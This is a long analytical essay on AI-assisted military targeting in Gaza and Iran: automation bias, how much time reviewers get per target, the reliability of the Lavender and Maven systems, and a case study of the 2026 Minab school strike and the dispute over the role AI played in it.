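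People who rarely find what they are searching for give up sooner, but later work by Wolfe's group suggested that haste was not the main cause of their misses. They had come to expect nothing, so they wanted stronger evidence before they reported a find. This is a problem for a reviewer whose last 300 targets were all correct. Even if she has enough time to notice the ambulances in a picture of a clinic, she may decide that there is probably a military explanation for them.

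Telling reviewers to object at the slightest doubt may catch more errors, but it also creates false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and reviewers catch eight of them but also question 5% of the 990 correct ones. They then raise about 58 objections, of which about 50 are mistaken. If each objection takes two hours to settle, staff spend about 100 hours on correct targets. That time may be worth spending to stop eight attacks on the wrong building. But because about six out of seven objections are mistaken, the officers who receive them may start to dismiss them quickly, including the ones that are right. Software that flags contradictions between databases can cause the same problem.

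Very reliable software also makes reviewers more likely to miss its errors. A research review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. They had learned that checking was rarely worth the trouble. If better software cut the number of wrong targets from 10 to five, but reviewers went from catching half of them to catching one in five, the number that got through would fall only from five to four.

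## Review time when software proposes targets

The best-known decision support systems that propose targets are Israel's Gospel and Lavender and the American Maven Smart System. They rely on several kinds of software that fail in different ways, though news reports tend to call them all "AI". *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military systems, argues that a criticism of one type does not always apply to another.

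An image detector searches pictures or video for objects it has learned to recognize from labelled examples, such as tanks or rocket launchers. In the imaginary port town, it could find the trucks outside the warehouse, but the pictures would not show whether the crates held shells or tinned food. A scoring model rates people or places by how closely they resemble known examples. It might give the grocer who owns the trucks a high score because he often phones an army supply officer.

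A language model, the technology behind chatbots, could condense twenty reports on the warehouse into a paragraph. Van Roo warns in *Measuring the Machines that Kill* that such a summary may sound confident but fail to mention an empty field or a date of 2013, which would be easy to spot in an ordinary database. Van Roo runs a company that sells AI to the US military, and was part of the Maven project's network of contractors from 2018 to 2020. A hurried reviewer might be better off with the original record than with a summary.

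### The Gospel and Lavender

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures that militants are thought to use. It generates targets "almost automatically", according to an Israeli press investigation cited in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. An analyst reportedly decides whether a proposal qualifies as a target and passes it to a more senior intelligence officer, who can confirm the strike (Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*). The Israeli military says the Gospel helps it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

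Lavender proposes people. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. He interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war that began in October 2023 and had worked with AI-generated targets. They described the following process:

1. Developers feed the program data on known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
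2. The program learns which features these people share. In a 2021 book about such systems, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gave examples such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.
3. The program gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely he or she is to be a militant.
4. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.
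5. Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", track these people and alert an officer when they enter their homes.

The number of targets depends on the threshold. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, and that his colleagues lowered the threshold on days without enough targets. The program then began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said the developers had included civil defence workers among the "Hamas operatives" in the training data. A model trained that way tends to give high scores to other people who communicate like rescue workers.

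### Maven, from data feeds to strike order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google withdrew the following year after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. The platform it built, the Maven Smart System, puts information from many sources on one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to the Washington think tank CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

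Image detectors search satellite pictures and drone video, and Maven outlines possible targets in yellow. It outlines friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike sites in blue (*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*). A blue outline might have alerted the gunship crew over the Kunduz hospital, which was on the no-strike list, but it would not have helped in Belgrade, where the databases listed the embassy at its old address.

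The user can select a yellow box and compare nearby aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. A program ranks the options. Maven then sends the request up the chain of command for approval. After the strike, analysts can assess the damage in the same system. In early 2024 Central Command's chief technology officer said the detectors had located rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea, and had helped narrow down targets in Iraq and Syria (OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024)).

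In late 2024, Palantir added Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. (In 2026 the Pentagon moved to drop Claude after Anthropic refused to lift its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.) Accounts differ on what Claude did. Air Force Times reports that it ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Van Roo thinks it almost certainly left the ranking to other programs and mainly helped analysts search and summarise documents. CSIS describes tools that answer questions in plain language and look for patterns in thousands of detections. The difference matters to reviewers because a language model's reasons for ranking one target above another are harder to check than the fixed criteria of a conventional ranking program.

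### What the speed claims count

The Israeli figures come from General Aviv Kochavi, who led the armed forces until early 2023. He gave one comparison in Ynet's *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says* and a more modest one in a speech covered by JNS's *IDF identifies as many targets in a month as it did*. For the United States, *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines Maven's use in the army's Scarlet Dragon exercises. Van Roo repeats a senior targeting officer's figures, which he takes partly from Wikipedia. GZERO Media (2026) gives figures from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven.

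| Source | Before | After | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochavi, in Ynet | 50 a year | 100 a day in May 2021 | Targets produced in Gaza |
| Kochavi, in JNS | One year | One or two months | Time to produce the same number of targets |
| Probasco | More than 2,000 people | About 20 people | Staff of a targeting cell with similar performance |
| Van Roo | 30 an hour | 80 an hour | Targets one officer processed |
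| Manson, in GZERO Media | About 1,000 a day | 5,000 a day | Targets Maven could process, before and after language models |

Kochavi's two comparisons imply very different increases in speed. A hundred targets a day would be 36,500 a year, or 730 times the old figure, while producing a year's targets in one or two months is only 6 to 12 times as fast. The larger figure compares an ordinary year with a few days of war, when a new directorate with hundreds of officers and soldiers was working, so it reflects extra people and wartime urgency as well as software. Israeli forces attacked half of the new targets, but Kochavi did not say whether reviewers had rejected the rest or the operation had ended before they could be attacked.

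In the American comparison, a cell of about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps performed as well as a much larger cell from the 2003 Iraq war that many consider the most efficient in US history. Probasco interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise in June 2023, but does not publish the measure used to compare the cells. The soldiers worked through simulations and fired live rounds at practice targets. This is good evidence that a small team can go quickly from detecting a target to firing on it, but it provides little evidence about whether the team would notice that a former barracks is now a school.

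Only the officer's figures come close to measuring review time. If he handled his targets one after another, his time per target fell from two minutes to 45 seconds. Colleagues may have checked the targets before he did, so the total review time may have been longer.

Army leaders hoped to go much faster, with units making 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets as well as choose them. If a cell of 20 people did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That goal predates the Iran war of 2026, in which US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

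### Accuracy figures from 2024

In tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather, according to Air Force Times. The training data contained a lot of desert, so the detectors did worse in other landscapes.

These figures are too old to describe the current system. Developers updated Maven in 90-day cycles. Soldiers told Probasco that they had noticed a detector getting worse as the weather changed and had worked with the developers to improve it. CSIS reports that Maven's overall performance has improved dramatically since 2024, but gives no new accuracy rate. Tech Brew still relied on the 2024 test in its coverage of the Iran war, which suggests that the Pentagon has not published newer results.

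Even a current figure, if given as a single accuracy rate, would not separate two kinds of mistake. A detector that overlooks a tank causes no strike, but one that labels a bus as a missile launcher might. The test also measured only whether the software recognised objects. A detector can correctly identify every truck at the warehouse without providing any evidence about what the building is for.

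Software's confidence scores can also overstate its accuracy. In 2021 an Air Force general said that an experimental targeting program had been right about 25% of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90%. He blamed the training data. A reviewer who used the confidence score to decide which targets needed a closer look would have skipped most of the errors.

### The account of 20-second reviews

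According to Abraham's sources, Lavender was at first one of several aids. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and concluded that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved Lavender's lists for general use. Officers no longer had to look at the raw intelligence or find out why the program had chosen someone.

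For alleged junior militants, the only remaining check was whether the target was a man. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a female voice on the phone meant the program had probably made a mistake. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target at this stage, handled dozens a day and added nothing except a stamp of approval.

The 20 seconds are therefore one officer's estimate for one step. A later article in +972 Magazine goes further than B.'s account by attributing the figure to "intelligence officers". After his check, the likely harm to civilians still had to be examined before a strike. But two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and B. said that in the first week staff hardly counted who was in the house. If so, the examination of civilian harm would seldom have made up for the short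 check before it.

Spending more time checking that the voice was male would not have helped much. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. That man would pass the check however long the reviewer listened. To find the error, the reviewer needed different information, such as a known recording of the militant's voice or a recent report of his location.

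The 10% error rate is also uncertain. With a sample of 300, the margin of sampling error is about three percentage points either way, and changes to the threshold could matter far more. As an invented example, suppose the program marks 20,000 people at a high threshold and 90% of them are militants, so 2,000 are not. Officers then lower the threshold and add 17,000 people, of whom only 60% are militants. The list now contains 8,800 people who are not militants, or 24% of the total. A check at one threshold therefore does not establish the error rate at a lower one.

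The sample also depended on how the checkers defined a Hamas member, which was in dispute. It seems to have tested whether the named person belonged to the group, not whether he was carrying the phone when the bomb fell, so tracking mistakes would add to the 10%.

Some of the officers defended the approach. One said there was no time in a war to investigate every junior militant, and that a margin of error was worth accepting. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, because grief and anger can distort a person's judgement in ways that they cannot distort a program's fixed criteria. But it supports using the software in addition to a careful check, and the process B. described had dropped most of that check. A commander also cannot tell from a list's average error rate whether he has done everything feasible to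 verify the next person on it.

### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military rejected the account. In a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it said that Lavender is "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources and not a list of confirmed militants whom forces may attack. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition and any further restrictions. Staff must also weigh the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians for each target. UPI (2024) reported that a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended the use of Lavender a few days after the investigation appeared.

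The military's claim about prediction is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. He described a program that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. He said that the military had used the program in Gaza in 2021, and stressed that people make the final decisions. The military may mean that a similarity score is not an identification until an analyst confirms it, or the program in the lecture may not be Lavender.

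The two accounts of the analyst's check may be compatible. The military described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war. A rule can require an independent examination without setting its length, and a unit can count listening to a voice as one. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

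RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to them. No outsider has been able to examine the sample, the approval logs or a list of people attacked by mistake. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concluded that four digital tools used in Gaza, taken together, rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, but that conclusion doesn't establish how long anyone spent on a target.

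Six insiders with direct experience are unlikely to have invented the whole process, so some units probably approved targets after very little checking. It is still unknown how many units did this, for how long, or how many people died as a result.

### Where the saved time goes

Supporters of automation argue that it gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and about 3% analysing it. They moved between eight or nine systems, and some compared printouts from terminals in different places. A connected system can also avoid the errors created by copying coordinates by hand. If software takes over this work, analysts can look for signs that a building has changed use, or reconsider a target just before the strike. *Beyond Targeting*, from Probasco's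 institute, CSET, similarly argues that such tools can make military planning faster with fewer people while preserving quality and human judgement.

Critics reply that armies do not adopt these systems to reduce analysts' workload. The Unit 8200 commander wrote of a "human bottleneck" both in finding targets and in approving them. Once software removes the bottleneck in finding targets, officers come under pressure to approve them faster. B. said that his superiors shouted for more targets. Another officer added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Manson told GZERO Media that American commanders still make the final decision, but that the ability to cross-check is eroding as the process speeds up. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House worries that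 approval could become a formality.

A rough calculation shows how both sides could be right. Suppose ten people work eight hours each, or 4,800 minutes in total. Each target takes 97 minutes to prepare and 3 minutes to review, as in Cukor's estimate, until new software cuts the preparation to 7 minutes.

| What the command does | Targets a day | Review time per target |
|---|---|---|
| Works without the software | 48 | 3 minutes |
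| Uses the software on the same number of targets | 48 | 93 minutes |
| Uses it on ten times as many | 480 | 3 minutes |
| Demands 600 targets | 600 | 1 minute |

In this example, the command can increase its targets tenfold before review time per target falls below the old level, so higher output does not prove that reviews are hastier. But harm can rise even if each target gets as much attention as before. If 1% of the targets are wrong and reviewers catch the same share of errors as before, ten times as many errors get through at 480 targets as at 48.

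Cutting staff has a similar effect. If 20 people do the work of 2,000, the staff time behind each target falls by 99%. By Cukor's estimate, analysis took 3% of the old time, so even if the 20 people did nothing but analyse, each target would get only a third as much analysis time as before. This calculation combines two rough figures from different settings, and many of the 2,000 may never have analysed a target. Still, if both savings are as large as claimed, it is hard to argue that each target gets more human thought.

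Kochavi described a similar change within one army. In 2019, officers spent hours discussing how to kill one Islamic Jihad commander in his flat without hurting his sleeping children, down to the angle of the bomb. In August 2022, Israel attacked 200 targets in 55 hours (All Israel News), or about one every 16 minutes. Kochavi presented this as progress in intelligence and target production. Staff may have prepared many of the 200 targets carefully in advance, so we cannot tell from the pace of the attacks how long they spent on each.

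The critics have somewhat better evidence about what happened to the time software saved. The early Gaza accounts, which are disputed, and the single case of the officer who went from 30 targets an hour to 80 both suggest that reviews got shorter. The supporters' evidence shows convincingly that software removes clerical work, but it does not show that commanders gave reviewers the saved time. Whether they do depends on how many targets they ask for and how many people they keep.

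### The figures that would settle it

Three kinds of data would show which side is right in a particular force:

- **Review time per target**, given as a full range, because an average of ten minutes could hide hundreds of approvals in 20 seconds.
- **The rejection rate**, with reasons. A reviewer who turns down a target because no aircraft is available has not found an error.
- **Errors caught and missed**, which requires someone to compare the reviewers' decisions with what investigators later learn about the targets.

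The rejection rate is informative only alongside an estimate of how many proposals are wrong. If 10% of a program's proposals are wrong and reviewers reject 1%, they have missed at least nine out of ten errors. If only 1% are wrong, the same rejection rate could mean they caught every error. A force would also need these figures from before it introduced the software, and for similar targets, since an isolated radar station needs less review than a house.

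Neither Israel nor the United States appears to publish any of the three, and there is no sign that any other force does. Kochavi's statement that Israel attacked half of its new targets is the closest thing to a rejection rate, but it doesn't include the reasons the others were not attacked. Van Roo adds that AI companies have published nothing on how their models perform in targeting. He wants tests of whether a language model flags outdated data, how often it misses protected sites compared with a human reviewer under time pressure, and whether targeting is more accurate with the model than without it, given the same amount of time. Some of the data would be easy to collect, since a system in which people open, approve and dismiss targets on a screen could record the time of each click.

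## The Minab school strike of 2026

US and Israeli air strikes on Iran began at 9:45 a.m. local time on Saturday, 28 February 2026, a school day in Iran. The attack on the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab came an hour later, according to the provincial governor, cited by Amnesty International UK. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds. The strike killed more children than any other American targeting error this century.

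The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its report. Most of the public detail about what went wrong comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN and The New York Times. Some of them worked on the inquiry and should know what it found. But outsiders cannot check their accounts against the documents, and officials who opposed the cuts to civilian protection staff, or who distrust AI, may have stressed the role of the cuts or of AI.

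### A school beside a base

The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful branch of Iran's military. The dates below come from Bloomberg's reporting and two summaries of a CNN investigation, Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* and Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*.

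| Date | At the site | In the US targeting system |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | A satellite image shows the school and the base in one compound | Analysts classify the site as an IRGC facility, in this period or earlier |
| 2016 | A fence separates the school from the base, and the school has its own entrance | The intelligence on the base dates from about this time or earlier |
| 2018 | An image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | The record does not change |
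| 2019 | The school operates openly | An analyst remarks on the changes in a tool with no link to the official database |
| After 2019 | The school operates openly | Staff review the building several more times, but nobody updates the record |
| December 2025 | An image shows dozens of people who seem to be playing in the yard | The record still describes an IRGC facility |
| February 2026 | Missiles hit the school on the 28th | Commanders set aside alerts about old data and approve the target |

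The record may never have been right about this building. Drop Site News, an American investigative outlet, found that the school had operated publicly for more than a decade, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*, so it may have been a school while it still stood inside the compound. If so, the analysts who first classified the site described the compound correctly but overlooked one of its buildings, and the fence later made that mistake easier to see.

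The New York Times reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery, and NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* adds that the school did not appear in it. Imagery of that age would date from about 2019, but the school's fence, painted walls and pitch were visible in commercial images by 2018. Either the officials' imagery was older or less detailed than the commercial images, or the officials saw the yard and did not recognise it as a school's.

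### The death toll

Estimates of the number of deaths range from about 150 to more than 180. Aydogan (2026), a reporter for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, gives the highest figures, which come from Iranian state media. In March, Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, and the International Commission of Jurists (2026), a human rights organisation, both reported at least 175 deaths. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, gives a lower total, also from March.

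| Source | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in Aydogan | 182 | 168 |
| Turse and the International Commission of Jurists | At least 175 | No separate figure |
| Boothby | 168 | No separate figure |
| Amnesty International, in Straight Arrow News | 156 | 120 |
| Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times | More than 150 | At least 123 |

The most detailed breakdown comes from Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who tried to impeach Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth over the war. Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب* reports that he listed at least 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents who had come to fetch their children, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. These total 156, matching Amnesty's count.

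Iranian state media reported that 168 children died, while other sources give 168 as the total number of deaths. Somebody may have mistaken an early total for a count of children, which would explain much of the gap. The lower figures are probably more accurate because they came later and include a breakdown. But the Iranian authorities shut down the internet when the war began, and Amnesty could not speak directly to witnesses or families for its first investigation.

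### The official record and the earlier reviews

The target record misled everyone who relied on it. The 2019 remark was correct, but the analyst had entered it in the wrong place. The New York Times reported that an analyst who noticed the apparent school told one other person. Neither account explains why the information went no further. The analyst may not have had permission to change MIDB, or may have thought a remark was enough.

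The later reviews are harder to explain, since each was another chance to correct the record. Officials on the inquiry told Bloomberg they were examining this failure. The reviewers had little chance of noticing the change if they saw only the record and an old picture. If they had newer pictures, the reviews failed for another reason, perhaps because reviewers were asked only whether the building was still standing.

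### What vetting could have meant

Accounts of the vetting seem to conflict. Bloomberg reported in the Los Angeles Times in June that Central Command, which ran the campaign, had vetted its targets beforehand. But CNN's sources said that analysts had not managed to update every relevant record before the bombing began, and that information on many targets was more than ten years old.

Both accounts can be true. An agency may endorse a target because its own information is as old as the record, so Central Command could have vetted the whole list without anyone looking at the school again.

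Central Command may also have checked some targets much more carefully than others. One of CNN's sources described a quick revalidation that prioritized the greatest dangers to US forces, such as missile sites and aircraft. Staff had mostly updated the records on these targets by the start of the war, but gave fixed sites lower priority.

This second explanation fits the CNN account better. Neither report says whether the agencies voted on the Minab target, or if so, when and on what evidence. "Vetted" could therefore mean anything from a fresh examination in February to a vote on an old target folder.

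The order of work made military sense, because a mobile launcher may move within hours and could kill American troops. But it left the buildings with the oldest records until last, and an attack on a building is more likely to kill civilians nobody knows are there. If staff had also ranked the records by age and by the chance that civilians were at the site, some fixed sites would have moved up the list.

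### The alerts that commanders set aside

The target-development software warned users when information was years old and needed checking again. According to Antena 3, a senior officer had to approve a target based on such information before it could go on the strike list. Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that senior commanders went ahead despite the warnings. Two of them said the commanders did so to move faster, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

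If that is right, this safeguard worked until commanders bypassed it. The Joint Chiefs' 2016 rules required staff to remove a target from the list once its intelligence passed the command's age limit. The software described to CNN seems to have let an officer keep the target instead by accepting the risk. Such an exception is useful for a missile launcher about to fire, but much harder to justify for a building that had stood in the same place for over a decade.

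The commanders may have seen many warnings. If much of the list was ten years old, a warning about the school would have looked like hundreds of others, and dropping every flagged target would have removed much of the first day's plan. That would help explain the decision but not justify it, since so many warnings would also have meant that the list as a whole was not ready.

### The checks closest to the strike

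The school was almost certainly not on the no-strike list. No published account mentions an entry for it, and *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that military experts said a target identified as a school would have come off the target list. The classification that made the building a target probably also kept it off the no-strike list. The school was easy to find in other sources, and Reuters found it by scanning Iranian business listings.

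Nobody from Central Command's civilian protection team reviewed the site. Officials told Bloomberg that this was partly because of staff cuts and partly because of a decision to leave the team out of planning. Even a full team would not have helped if nobody had consulted it. These reviews were routine but not mandatory, and the officials did not know whether one would have raised questions about the school. A specialist who searched public sources for nearby schools would probably have found it, but one person with more than 1,000 targets to review might never have reached Minab.

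Estimating the harm to people near the target would not have corrected the mistake about what the target was. But if the analyst used the seven-year-old imagery, the commander should have received another warning under the 90-day rule for images. Nobody has reported whether that happened.

Former military leaders told Albergotti that reviewers would normally recheck targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed something odd, they could ask for software to compare old and new pictures. His sources did not know whether anyone had requested this comparison for Minab. Reviewers who saw only the old picture would have had little reason to request it.

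There is also no report of a drone or an observer watching the school that day, and the missiles had no crew who could have seen it. Seven of the dead were parents who had come for their children, so anyone watching would probably have seen families at the gate.

### A thousand targets in a day

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, about one every 86 seconds. The Pentagon counted 13,000 targets struck in the first weeks, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which summarises an article in The Atlantic.

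Attacking 1,000 targets in one day works out to one every 86 seconds, but that figure measures the pace of the attacks, not the length of the reviews. The Minab compound was a deliberate target, meaning one planned in advance, and probably came from a list that Central Command had built up over decades. Staff could have spent weeks reviewing each target in earlier years, and all 1,000 could still have been attacked in one day.

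President Trump's administration demanded an overwhelming attack in the last days of February, and officials on the inquiry said this shortened the time for finalising targets. A large first day of strikes also increases the number of old records that staff must refresh beforehand. CNN's sources spoke of thousands of targets. In a hypothetical example with invented staffing and a ten-day period, 20 analysts working ten hours a day could spend two hours on each of 1,000 records, but only half an hour on each of 4,000.

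Bloomberg also found that staff used to need hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, which included assessing how the targets fitted the aims of an operation. Before the Iran campaign, they used the Maven Smart System to do much of this work in several minutes. This figure is for assembling lists and does not measure how long anyone spent checking what a building was. No published source gives the review time for the Minab target.

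The administration chose the deadline. Laurie Blank, a law scholar who advised the Pentagon's general counsel from 2022 to 2024, told Bloomberg that haste can lead to errors. She said rushing to hit planned targets is different from acting hastily in response to an attack, especially in a war a country starts by choice. The planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and might have lost the advantage of surprise if they had delayed. But they could have started the war by striking fewer targets and left the unchecked buildings for later.

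### The disputed role of AI

Many critics blamed AI within days of the strike. In mid-March, Albergotti reported that former military officials and others who knew about parts of the campaign instead blamed the people who had compiled the target lists, missed the changes in the satellite images and failed to add public information to the database. By their account, the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, not to recheck fixed ones. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can.

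The officials who described the inquiry to Bloomberg in September also blamed old data, but said some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Some staff expected the system to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why those staff expected this.

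Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in that data, and that nothing showed its software had failed in the Minab strike. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users' understanding of such tools often differs from what the contracts state.

Palantir's denial and the finding of over-reliance can both be true. Software can work as its contract requires while its users expect a check that it doesn't perform. Staff who assumed the record was sound because the software gave no warning would have made an error of omission.

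CNN's report helps explain the users' expectation, because another part of the targeting system did warn about old data. Staff who worked in Maven may have assumed that any such warning would reach them there. Or the warning may have disappeared once a senior officer had approved the target, so that everyone later in the process saw a record without it. Neither explanation has direct support yet, but the Pentagon could test both by checking what each user saw on the screen.

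After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it has already caught some anomalies. The feature suggests that the check some staff had counted on was technically possible, though adding it was not an admission of fault.

Maven's role in the choice of target is less clear. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, cites a March report by The Washington Post that the military used Maven to generate and rank targets in the campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said humans made the final decisions. Planners had put the IRGC's navy near the top of their priorities, so any competent ranking, by software or by hand, would have placed a supposed naval facility high on the list.

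The available evidence indicates that people, not AI, mistook the school for a base years earlier and failed to correct the error. Software probably helped them carry it into the first day's strikes faster and with less scrutiny. The officials Bloomberg quotes are better placed to judge this than Albergotti's sources, who spoke before Central Command had received the inquiry's report. But "relied too much" is a judgement, and without the report outsiders cannot tell whether it describes two analysts or the whole headquarters.

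### Whether more time would have saved the school

More time to review the same record would almost certainly not have helped. Staff had already reviewed the building several times, over years when no attack was imminent, without changing the record.

Analysts would need time to follow up the alerts. For a hypothetical list of 500 fixed sites with old data, comparing an old picture of each site with a new one at ten minutes per site would take about 83 hours, or slightly more than one working day for ten people. The comparison might miss some changes of use, because many military buildings look much the same afterward. The school was an easier case, because an analyst who saw a fence, a separate gate and dozens of people in a yard would probably have asked what the building was.

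But the analyst noticed the changes in 2019, and the target still stayed on the list for another seven years. A new picture would have saved the school only if the person looking at it could also correct the record or stop the strike. Haste explains why nobody checked for errors one last time, but not why the error had gone uncorrected until then.

### The legal assessments

Joseph Orenstein, who wrote the Just Security analysis of the strike, considers the failure to keep the intelligence current a violation in its own right. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) quotes his conclusion that attackers must have current, verified intelligence before they approve a strike on a fixed site in a "non-denied environment", meaning one they can observe. Although American officials could hardly visit Minab, commercial satellites had photographed the school repeatedly, and those images were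 enough to show that the site had changed.

Amnesty reached a similar conclusion. According to Dawn's *Minab school strike violated humanitarian law*, Amnesty said that if US forces had relied on outdated intelligence, they seriously violated the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Human Rights Watch (2026) called for a war crimes investigation that would also examine whether those responsible should have known that the school was there and full of children.

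American politicians who defended the military, such as Senator John Kennedy, called the strike a mistake. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, replies that a mistake in choosing the target does not excuse those responsible, and that failing to maintain no-strike lists could itself break the law.

In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran went further, finding reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to conclude that a US attack on a sports complex the same day as the school strike was a war crime. The Iranian newspaper Tehran Times reported in *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war* that the mission also found the school strike indiscriminate and saw no evidence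 that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

The mission called the school "the intended point of impact". This rules out a missile that was aimed at the base next door and missed, but it does not mean the planners knew they were aiming at a school. The mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is also much lower than the standard a criminal court needs to convict.

The alerts may be the most important legal evidence. An officer who saw only "IRGC facility" in the official database could claim the reasonable, good-faith belief that satisfies the American reading of the law. That claim would be much harder for a commander who had received an alert that the information was years old and had a separate duty to approve it. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders had a specific reason to doubt the information.

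The introduction to Boothby's post mentions the question of why Iran would put a school beside a military facility, and Amnesty said Iran should move civilians away from such facilities where feasible. Even if Iran failed to do this, the attacker still had to verify the target.

### The American position

The US government has never publicly accepted responsibility, although an initial internal inquiry had found by early March that American forces were probably responsible. Trump at first blamed Iran, then said he didn't know enough about the strike. In July he suggested on Fox News that nobody would ever be able to establish the facts. The White House has repeated that the United States does not target civilians, which does not address the charge that it failed to check the target.

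In May, Cooper told Congress that the school was on an active IRGC cruise missile base, according to Common Dreams. That is hard to reconcile with satellite images showing that a fence had separated the school from the base for about ten years. Even if the base was active, that would not have made the school a lawful target.

### The unpublished report

Cooper ordered the full investigation in March and appointed an Air Force general from outside his command to lead it. The general's report reached Central Command in April and was still under review there in June, according to the Los Angeles Times. By September, officials were saying that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In public, the Pentagon has maintained that it is still going on.

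Members of Congress have sought answers since the second week of the war. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part AI had played in identifying the school as a target, and the Pentagon declined to answer publicly because of the investigation. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted the report (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). In July, a group of Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the Pentagon did not release them by that deadline.

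In October, Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon staff that they meant to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg. That month, more than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth about civilian casualties in Iran.

The annual defence policy bill is the most promising route to the report's release. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks to force its release, according to The Straits Times. The House wording is weak because the 30 days do not begin while the Pentagon describes the investigation as unfinished. It also requires the Pentagon to give the report only to the committee, not to the public.

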